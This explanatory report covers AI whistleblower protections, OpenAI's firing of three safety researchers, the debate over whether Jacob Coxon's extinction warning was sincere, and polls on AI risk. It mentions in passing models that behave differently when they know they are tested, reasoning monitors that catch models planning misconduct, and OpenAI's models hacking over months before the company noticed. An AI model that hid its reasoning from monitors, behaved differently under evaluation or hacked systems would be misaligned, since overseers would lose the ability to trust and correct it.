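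| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill, not passed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violations, security weaknesses and serious dangers | No |

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, matters more than any other law to staff at the American labs. It imposes safety duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as such companies from public information, but the list is probably longer now. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They may not mislead the public about those risks. Any employee who reasonably believes that a company has broken these rules can report it to the authorities under the state's general law.

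A smaller group, which the statute calls "covered employees", can also report dangers that break no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* describes them as staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

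The definition of a covered employee is unclear. LawAI argues that it could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who assess catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. Narrow definitions have hurt whistleblowers before. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that after Congress protected staff of public companies who reported fraud against shareholders, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary.

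SB 53 does not cover contractors, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Early drafts did cover them, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, and the bill's sponsor later said he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

According to the text on FindLaw, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

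If a company retaliates, the employee can sue and needs to show only that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This rule gives employees strong protection, but the state's fine is much weaker. It is at most $10,000 per violation, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

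Coxon's thread warning about the race would probably fail every requirement for legal protection. He worked on pretraining, so he may not have been a covered employee. He posted on X, which is not on the list of permitted recipients. He also described a general situation that breaks no law, rather than a specific danger from a particular system.

An alignment researcher would have a reasonable claim to protection if she wrote to the attorney general that her lab's next model was likely to escape its developers' control, and gave test results to support this. Any employee would have a good claim after reporting that the lab, to beat a rival, had skipped a test required by its published plan. California law therefore protects people who report some of the things a race might lead a company to do, but it does not clearly protect someone who says publicly that racing itself is dangerous.

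The authorities might not be able to do much with the first of those reports because, as LawAI points out, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law. Companies also have little duty to give an early warning. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, labs must publish an assessment of catastrophic risk for each model, but do not have to report the specifics of a risk, or act on it, until harm has occurred. That leaves employees to decide whether to warn anyone sooner, and they may not know whether the law covers them.

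Coxon did not need a whistleblower law to post his opinions, because he had already left and did not publish any company documents. Whistleblower laws matter much more to people who want to keep their jobs or who have documents to show.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider range of people than SB 53, including former staff, job applicants and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks SB 53's omission of relatives could discourage reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where couples often both work in AI. Under the directive, employers with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond in substance within three months. People can also go straight to a public authority. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reports about AI companies.

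The directive also protects some public disclosures. It covers people who have reported a breach to the authorities and seen no proper action within the deadline. It also covers people with good reason to think that a breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authorities would not deal with it. This protection is close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter, but it applies only to breaches of EU law in certain fields.

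Since August 2026 the EU whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. An employee who could show that a lab had neglected this duty because of competition would have a good case, but a general warning about the race would not report a breach. The directive may also do little for a researcher fired by an American employer in San Francisco. Google DeepMind's London staff come under separate British law, which protects people who report dangers to health or safety.

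No American federal law specifically protects people who report AI risks. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support, and argued that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage staff from talking to the government.

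In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), has its own section against retaliation.

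The Grassley bill would cover former employees and contractors, and would let them report to Congress as well as to regulators. Someone who proved retaliation could get their job back with double the lost pay. The bill would also stop employers from using confidentiality agreements against people who made protected reports. But it would not protect public posts, so Coxon's thread would not qualify either.

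Gitau and colleagues support the bill but see gaps in it. The bill protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" only if the company failed to respond appropriately. They warn that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They also want the bill to cover equity explicitly, since courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares, and to protect outside evaluators and foreign staff whose visas depend on their jobs.

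### The researchers OpenAI fired

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all publicly expressed alarm. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy to be allowed to say so.

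Korbak, Wang and Balesni were at the centre of OpenAI's safety work. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang had coined the term "pacing" as the July staff letter used it. Balesni had studied how models behave when they know they are being tested.

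The most detailed account of the firings is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. In September, its security team called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team saw that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with the outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

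OpenAI defended firing the three researchers on 9 October, hours after they published their letter. Its research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They added that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe it. They also said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas.

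The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it objected to how he had communicated with METR, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report published by Global News. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI and, according to the letter, carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". All three said that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they were accused of mishandling.

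They had also been arguing with the company about the designs themselves. Today's models usually write out their reasoning in words before they answer, so people can read it and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. The three had warned inside OpenAI that some possible new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. OpenAI agrees that the industry needs to preserve this ability to monitor models. But an outside researcher can't assess a new design without knowing something about it, and labs guard their designs more closely than almost anything else.

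Both sides seem to accept that there was contact with outsiders about safety, but they disagree about whether the information was sensitive and whether OpenAI had allowed staff to share it. The disappearing messages could have been meant to hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details of a personnel matter, but without them outsiders can't check its claim of a further breach. Mowshowitz noted that most outside commentators believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. That is a reason to doubt the company's account, but it doesn't establish what was on the phones.

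OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said the document in his case was a paper on safety preparations, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security at the company. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns.

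SB 53 was probably meant to cover staff like these three, and it could protect their warnings to managers about new designs if those warnings described a specific enough danger. If they sued and showed that the warnings had contributed to their firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information. But the law does not list outside evaluators among the people a covered employee may tell, so it would not protect what the three sent to METR or any other independent researcher, even though Korbak's job depended on talking with such people.

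The letter's main concern was the effect on people still at OpenAI. If conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for sudden dismissal, the letter said, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Sayidali and colleagues had made a similar point in August about Ryan Beiermeister, the OpenAI safety executive who lost her job after objecting to a risky product. They argued that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that her former colleagues know this.

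Anthropic took a clearer approach that October, when it agreed to let METR's staff into its offices and internal systems. It told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model designs. The exceptions include the subject that most worried the three researchers, so METR may learn less than it needs to. But Anthropic's researchers at least know which subject they could be fired for discussing with METR.

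## Are the warnings sincere, or staged publicity?

Jacob Coxon wrote in his thread that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but many readers thought it was. The journalist Garrison Lovely described the reaction as "conspiracy theories" in his newsletter Obsolete, but the doubters made different accusations. Some think AI companies encourage talk of doom because it makes their products sound powerful, or because frightened governments will pass rules that keep smaller rivals out. Others think wealthy donors paid for a campaign. A few think Coxon was playing a part, which is the only one of these accusations that requires him to have lied about his fears.

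### Doom as advertising

Four days after the thread, Kat Tenbarge, who writes the feminist newsletter Spitfire News, published *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026). She called apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation, and her subtitle described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". She contrasted the companies' gains with the harm people already suffer from AI, such as pollution, fake nude images and disinformation.

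The argument is older than ChatGPT. In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He complained that critics often accept a company's boasts and recast them as dangers. For example, a social media company tells advertisers it can change what people buy, and a documentary then warns that the company controls people's minds. Both assume the advertising works as well as the company claims, which Vinsel doubted. Weiss-Blatt, who writes about how the media cover technology, later used "AI Panic Marketing" for Sam Altman's warnings and "Panic-as-a-Business" for campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

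Some of Coxon's thread reads like an advertisement, since a salesman could promise the same AI that hacks anything and transforms any field overnight. But Vinsel was describing an effect that critics can produce without meaning to. He was also mainly annoyed by people who repeat claims they can't check, and Coxon had spent three years building the models.

Tenbarge goes further than Vinsel and thinks the companies push the message on purpose. Her best evidence is that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when Coxon posted, and the value of their shares depends heavily on investors' expectations of how powerful future models will be.

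But a company that wants to look powerful has better ways to advertise. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, which showed what its models could do without any warning that AI might kill people. Jensen Huang's reaction is also hard to explain if warnings of doom are good publicity. His company, Nvidia, supplies chips to much of the industry and so gains from almost any excitement about AI. Yet he condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile of Coxon.

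The share sales give the advertising theory little support either. In mid-September Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to *Politico*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. If OpenAI had stirred up fear to raise its share price, it would presumably have wanted to sell while the fear was at its height. Anthropic went ahead with its sale, and was still sending investors new filings in October. Neither decision settles much, because OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to wait, and nobody can know what investors would have offered for Anthropic if Coxon had kept quiet.

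### Rules that would suit the biggest labs

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued on the *All-In* podcast that the warnings serve a push for regulation, and Amuse on X developed his argument. Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of development among leading companies, and regulating any developer that refused to join. He also discussed a government waiver from antitrust law that would let competitors agree on a pace. Amuse on X compared this with occupational licensing, in which the first firms to qualify help write the rules for later entrants. Start-ups and universities can't afford the hundreds of compliance lawyers that a big lab can.

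Sacks said that "the ultimate target is open source", meaning models that anyone can download and run. Once a developer releases a model this way, it can't recall the model or monitor how people use it. A law that allowed only models their developers could monitor or withdraw would therefore rule out open models without mentioning them. Amodei says he opposes a blanket ban, and Amuse on X accepts that he may be sincere, but such a law would have the same effect whatever his intentions.

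The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how people with moral motives and people with commercial ones can support the same rule without conspiring. Baptists supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they sincerely thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they made more money when the legal shops were shut. If Coxon wants limits on AI for moral reasons and the labs want them for profit, the labs' motives are no evidence about his.

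One of Coxon's remarks fits Sacks's theory. He said on *Meet the Press* that Congress should let the current labs regulate themselves for now, which is roughly what an ally of the labs might ask for. But the limits he wants would apply first to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies he had accused of acting irresponsibly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had also given millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political fund set up in 2025 to oppose strict AI laws, which suggests that not all of the industry wants regulation.

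Two days after the thread, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, wrote that Coxon was "acting genuinely and with good intentions", and that the publicity did not amount to a conspiracy or a scheme to capture regulation. Lambert has as much reason as anyone to side with Sacks. He supports open models and expects severe restrictions on them if someone deliberately uses one for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. He also thinks complete human extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

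### What Coxon planned

Coxon planned the thread, revising it with a friend, asking roughly ten people to share it, and giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive. The Journal published its story at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, apparently a few minutes early by mistake, and Coxon's first post followed 18 minutes later, according to Amuse on X.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network were the first three people to quote his post, all within 15 minutes. All three work for groups that campaign or publish research on AI risk. Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out the same day. The fourteenth person to quote the post, after about 27 minutes, worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members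 treat preventing an AI catastrophe as a priority.

By his own account, Coxon had asked people to share the thread and had talked to Kokotajlo about leaving before he quit, so the quick reposts were to be expected and aren't evidence of something larger. Amuse on X found it hard to believe that three professional advocates happened to be watching a nearly dormant account at 8 p.m. on a Tuesday, but the reposts can be explained without that coincidence. It was also only about 5 p.m. in San Francisco, where Coxon posted from a park bench, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

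Some of these groups share a donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Amuse on X therefore doubts that the groups are independent of the company, but concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The suspicion is less plausible because Calvin has published a list of complaints about Anthropic and Kokotajlo told Coxon he was right to leave it, neither of which would help protect Tallinn's investment.

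Groups worried about AI run organised publicity. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they were recruiting online content creators to warn the public. At an event in Berkeley hosted by the Frame Fellowship, people who usually make videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on explaining that AI could wipe out humanity. So a campaign in some sense existed five months before Coxon's thread. The campaign's supporters had good reason to share the thread when it appeared, but that doesn't mean they produced it.

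Lambert called the publicity "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He suspected that Coxon had told advocacy groups in advance, perhaps that morning, and asked them to share the thread, which he considered normal. He put most weight on the fact that nobody involved, including Coxon, seemed to know how far it would spread. Coxon gave Hindustan Times a similar account, saying that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice.

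These people also belong to a small community. Coxon and Joe Benton were on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three of its six members went on to work for AI labs. Friends with similar training and jobs may well reach the same conclusion at about the same time, though outsiders who see two former teammates denounce the same company in one week could easily suspect a plan.

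### The claim that Coxon was a front

Sacks suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already intending to leave in public. Amuse on X, which usually agrees with Sacks, said this was unproven. Ben Goertzel (2026) made the fullest version of the case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, has spent decades trying to build it, so he has his own reasons to dislike calls for a pause.

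Goertzel looked into Coxon's life before OpenAI and concluded that he was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had chosen his moment. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London residence and event space for people interested in technology and politics, which has reportedly taken grants from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. Goertzel took that figure from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates non-profits, and cautioned that the records naming recipients no longer seem to be public. He added that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service, has long advised talented people to take jobs at AI labs and change them from within.

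If this is right, Coxon was worried about AI before he worked on it, which makes it less likely that he was faking. Goertzel himself called Coxon's fears "heartfelt". But Goertzel's research does undermine the popular story of an ordinary programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. Coxon has not hidden his earlier interest. He told Hindustan Times that *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, had shaped his views when he was at school.

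His career would also be odd for an infiltrator, since he spent three years making models more capable. A friend remembered urging him to move away from pretraining because it could be dangerous, but Coxon stayed. He said he had assumed governments would slow the technology down if they ever needed to. Free Press Journal reported that he arranged a move into safety research only a week before he quit, though according to another account he considered such a move and decided against it.

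The most damaging evidence concerns Coxon's denial that he had worked with third parties. On 24 September the technology and politics site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with him on media appearances. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarised the evidence as two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September, the day after his thread. That same day, Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on his whistleblowing and coming out. Coxon replied, "Not at all."

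*AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, argued that the email shows the answer was false. It added that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, to run at the same time as Coxon's. Coxon later gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. The email doesn't contradict this, because it dates from the day after the announcement.

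Still, even without the publicists, Coxon's "not at all" was a poor answer, given the newspaper exclusive and the people he had asked to share the thread. He may have thought Baier was asking whether somebody had put him up to it. But neither he nor the firm replied to Pirate Wires, and Amuse on X reported that he cancelled an appearance on *All-In* on the morning Sacks planned to question him about the timing. There is some reason to be careful with Coxon's statements about his own publicity.

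The publicity firm's involvement falls well short of showing that Coxon was a front. Publicists book interviews for people who are suddenly in the news, and Coxon needed the help. Gizmodo covered the interviews as a media tour and marvelled at how little of what he said was new. The firm's client list does not point to a single cause either. It has worked for Yudkowsky and MIRI, but also for Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of the focus on human extinction, who thinks it distracts from harm that AI does now. Asianet Newsable noted that the Pirate Wires report did not show that Coxon had made up his warnings.

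### What leaving cost him

A sacrifice is harder to fake than a statement, which a publicist can improve. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that employers can learn something about a job applicant from a university degree even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people would find the degree too hard to get. An act that works this way is called a costly signal, and it is believable because someone who lacked the quality in question would have to give up too much to do it.

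A resignation shows sincerity only if leaving costs more than a publicity-seeker would expect to gain, but no more than a sincere person would be willing to lose. Suppose a researcher would lose $500,000 in shares by leaving. A sincere researcher who can no longer bear the work might accept that. A publicity-seeker might value worldwide fame at $10 million but see only one chance in a hundred of getting it. The expected gain is then $100,000, so the publicity-seeker stays. If the chance rises to one in ten, the expected gain is $1 million and the publicity-seeker resigns too, so outsiders can no longer tell from the resignation which kind of person left.

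Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, though nobody has published what they were worth. He told Axios that staff must stay for six months before any shares vest, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. RedState drew the opposite lesson from the same fact, writing that without vested shares he had no financial stake in the company. RedState is right that he owned none, but if he had stayed two more months, he would have had shares in a company that might soon be worth $2 trillion.

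The timing is the best evidence that he was sincere. A publicity-seeker would have waited until November, collected the first shares, and posted the same thread then. Waiting carried some risk, since interest in the summer's hacking incidents might have faded. Giving up the equity also brought him publicity, because Axios made it the headline of its scoop. But it would be a strange plan to give up a large and nearly certain sum for the extra publicity.

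Other facts weaken the signal. Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, so he could probably afford the loss better than most 27-year-olds. He has said the money barely affected his decision, according to Free Press Journal, and a sacrifice that someone hardly notices is weaker evidence of what they believe. Through those shares, he also still gains if investors value AI companies more highly. However, accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise its share price, and he will find it harder to sell now that Altman has ruled out a listing this year.

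Coxon also gained a great deal. Within days he had nearly 300,000 followers on an account he had opened in January, according to Kleine Zeitung. He gave interviews to several of the largest American news organisations. He told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, as Goertzel noted. He is now a far more attractive recruit for such a group than he was in August.

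But Coxon's sincerity has to be judged by what he could have expected on 8 September, before he posted. The nearest precedent, Mrinank Sharma's letter in February, had not made Sharma a household name. Coxon had a better chance of fame because a national newspaper had agreed to cover his resignation, but nothing suggested he would be famous by the next morning. Someone who cared only about publicity would probably have waited for the shares.

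Giving up shares will be weaker evidence that researchers who resign after Coxon are sincere than it was in his case. They know that one thread can make an unknown employee famous overnight, so a publicity-seeker among them has more reason to give up shares than one would have had before September.

Kokotajlo sent a stronger signal than Coxon when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers in 2024, because he risked shares he had already earned at a time when few people outside the field were following such departures. Jan Leike probably sacrificed much less, because he went straight from OpenAI to Anthropic, another leading lab. Evan Hubinger has kept his job, but he said publicly that his employer had no plan for controlling superintelligence. He said this just as the company was preparing to sell shares, some of which he presumably owns, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to help the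 company.

Lambert thinks many lab employees are sincere but "out of touch", because they work among people who treat AI with a kind of religious energy. Forfeiting equity doesn't count against that view, because a sacrifice can show only that someone believes what they say.

### What the polls asked

In a poll of 2,064 American adults, 26% thought that AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Public First conducted the poll online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, less than a week after Coxon's thread.

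That figure concerns AI leaders, and Coxon was not one. By the time of the poll, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for a slower pace, so many respondents were probably thinking of them. Someone could easily distrust a chief executive with shares to sell and still believe an employee who had given up his. The people who did not choose "marketing stunt" didn't necessarily trust the warnings, since some may have had no opinion. Landymore wrote that the public was by and large "buying" what AI leaders were saying, a slightly stronger claim than the figure supports.

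Headlines reported that 63% of Americans saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) broke this down into 17% who thought it would almost certainly happen, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Without the "moderate" answers, the figure falls to 37%, which is no longer a majority. Politico's own summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that these people say AI "could destroy humanity one day", which is a much weaker belief than thinking it will. Party made little difference. About 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

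In a Public First poll, 48% of Americans chose to pause AI development to reduce the risks, and 31% chose to continue for the benefits. In the five other countries polled, support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report. A CBS News poll published on 18 September found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The two results need not conflict, since people who want AI to slow down have to choose between pausing and continuing if a poll offers nothing in between.

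Two polls taken before Coxon's thread also covered the end of humanity. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025, according to Android Central, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported on a poll of registered voters in early summer, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

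| Poll | Dates | Who answered | What people judged | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Americans | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely | Android Central |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | The Argument |
| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or higher; 37% significant or higher | The Blaze |

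The difference between 27% and 63% in the last two rows is not good evidence of Coxon's influence. Comparing rows in the same way would show that fear of AI halved between October 2025 and June 2026, from 53% to 27%. That is hard to believe, because the yearly Bentley-Gallup survey (Gallup, 2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in those months after two years of improvement, and that young adults' attitudes changed the most.

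Wording explains much of the difference. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of disaster might call that a moderate risk when Politico's pollsters ask and still tell The Argument that extinction is not likely. The apparent change in concern is a rise of 36 points, a rise of 10 or a fall of 10, depending on which of Politico's answers an analyst compares with The Argument's 27%. The samples also differ, since one poll covered registered voters and the other all adults. Sampling error is only about two points with about 2,000 respondents, so a larger sample would not fix the problem. A separate YouGov survey found 41% very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but it did not ask about AI in particular.

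The polls also measure how likely people think disaster is, which isn't the same as how much they care. Only 6% of The Argument's respondents put AI among their two most important issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off that list, and only about 2% both thought it was likely and listed AI. If Coxon's thread affected the public, it may have drawn the attention of people who were already worried, which none of the three polls in the table could detect on its own.

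To measure a change in opinion, pollsters must ask comparable samples the same questions before and after the event. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to doing this. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, asking the same core questions about AI each time. It drew both samples from a randomly recruited panel. Both surveys came before Coxon resigned, so they give a baseline. If the centre repeats the questions, the results could show whether opinion changed after July, but it would still be hard to separate the effect of Coxon's thread from that of the hacking incidents or of the chief executives who spoke out the same week.

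## Does a sincere resignation show that the danger is real?

Jacob Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he sincerely fears AI might kill everyone within a few years. Whether anyone else should share that fear depends on what he could see at the labs that outsiders can't, and on whether he would have been just as afraid if the danger were small.

### The missing documents

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon's thread was vague and offered no proof. She wrote that he named no project that a regulator could shut down and no executive who should step down, and shared no emails or screenshots of a company ignoring a warning sign. She expected the thread to cause more anxiety than change. She also quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and thought this would lead to "terrible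 policy". Another journalist she quoted, Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed no non-public information about their practices.

This description is mostly fair, though Coxon did propose a remedy, pacing agreements, in one of his seven posts. His defenders can answer that he was writing about where the industry is heading, which is no secret, so a leaked email would add little. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 AI researchers, noted that the leading companies often claim in public to be on track for recursive self-improvement. Axios reported that on the Sunday before Coxon posted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes.

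Coxon could have supported other parts of the thread better. For example, he wrote that executives who sound sensible in the press are frightened in private, and he could have described one of these private conversations without naming anyone. His confidentiality agreement limited what he could publish, but the main reason for the lack of detail may be that he had no misconduct to document. He told interviewers that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety.

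Forlini saw one advantage in the lack of detail, since other researchers may find it easier to speak up if nobody expects proof from them. That would probably produce more warnings, but outsiders would learn less from each one, because people can give warnings without proof whether or not the danger is great.

The labs have supplied more specific evidence than Coxon did. Nathan Lambert, citing OpenAI's own account of the summer's hacking, wrote in Interconnects that OpenAI's models had misbehaved over a period of months and that the company did not learn of some hacks for weeks. Anthropic's August risk assessment, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, still rated the risk of its AI causing a catastrophe through automated research as low. But the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before and saw "early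 signs of potential acceleration". A regulator could ask to see the tests behind that judgement.

### Who counts as an expert

Clément Delangue, who likened Coxon to an air-conditioning technician asked about climate change, has a commercial interest in this argument. His company, Hugging Face, hosts open models, and he said in Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars* that letting everyone inspect the technology is more responsible than trusting a handful of labs. He could still be right that building a model doesn't qualify someone to predict what it will do to humanity.

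AI has no equivalent of climatologists, specialists who have tested their methods against decades of measurements, though his comparison assumes it does. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) stated that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In the same interview he said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

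Alignment researchers are the nearest equivalent to climatologists, and several of them agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed him within hours. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Their agreement is a good answer to Delangue, because the warning no longer depends much on whether a pretraining researcher is the right person to ask.

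Hubinger wrote in a follow-up post that current models pose a "low" risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, a qualification most headlines left out. So his estimate depends heavily on a forecast that AI systems will soon be able to improve themselves with little human help.

Lambert doubts the forecast because he thinks people at the labs underestimate how much human decisions and limited resources slow research. He argues that today's models are superhuman at mathematics and software engineering but have "massive limitations" in intuition and creativity. He expects self-improvement to be "lossy", with much smaller gains than the labs predict. He grants that many of these researchers bet on AI early and have forecast its abilities better than he could have, but says this doesn't make their next forecast right.

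Some experts don't think the danger is real. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will decide what information people see. He puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which lists estimates as high as 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton and LeCun disagree about the danger even though they shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the same line of research.

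### Who joins a lab, and who leaves

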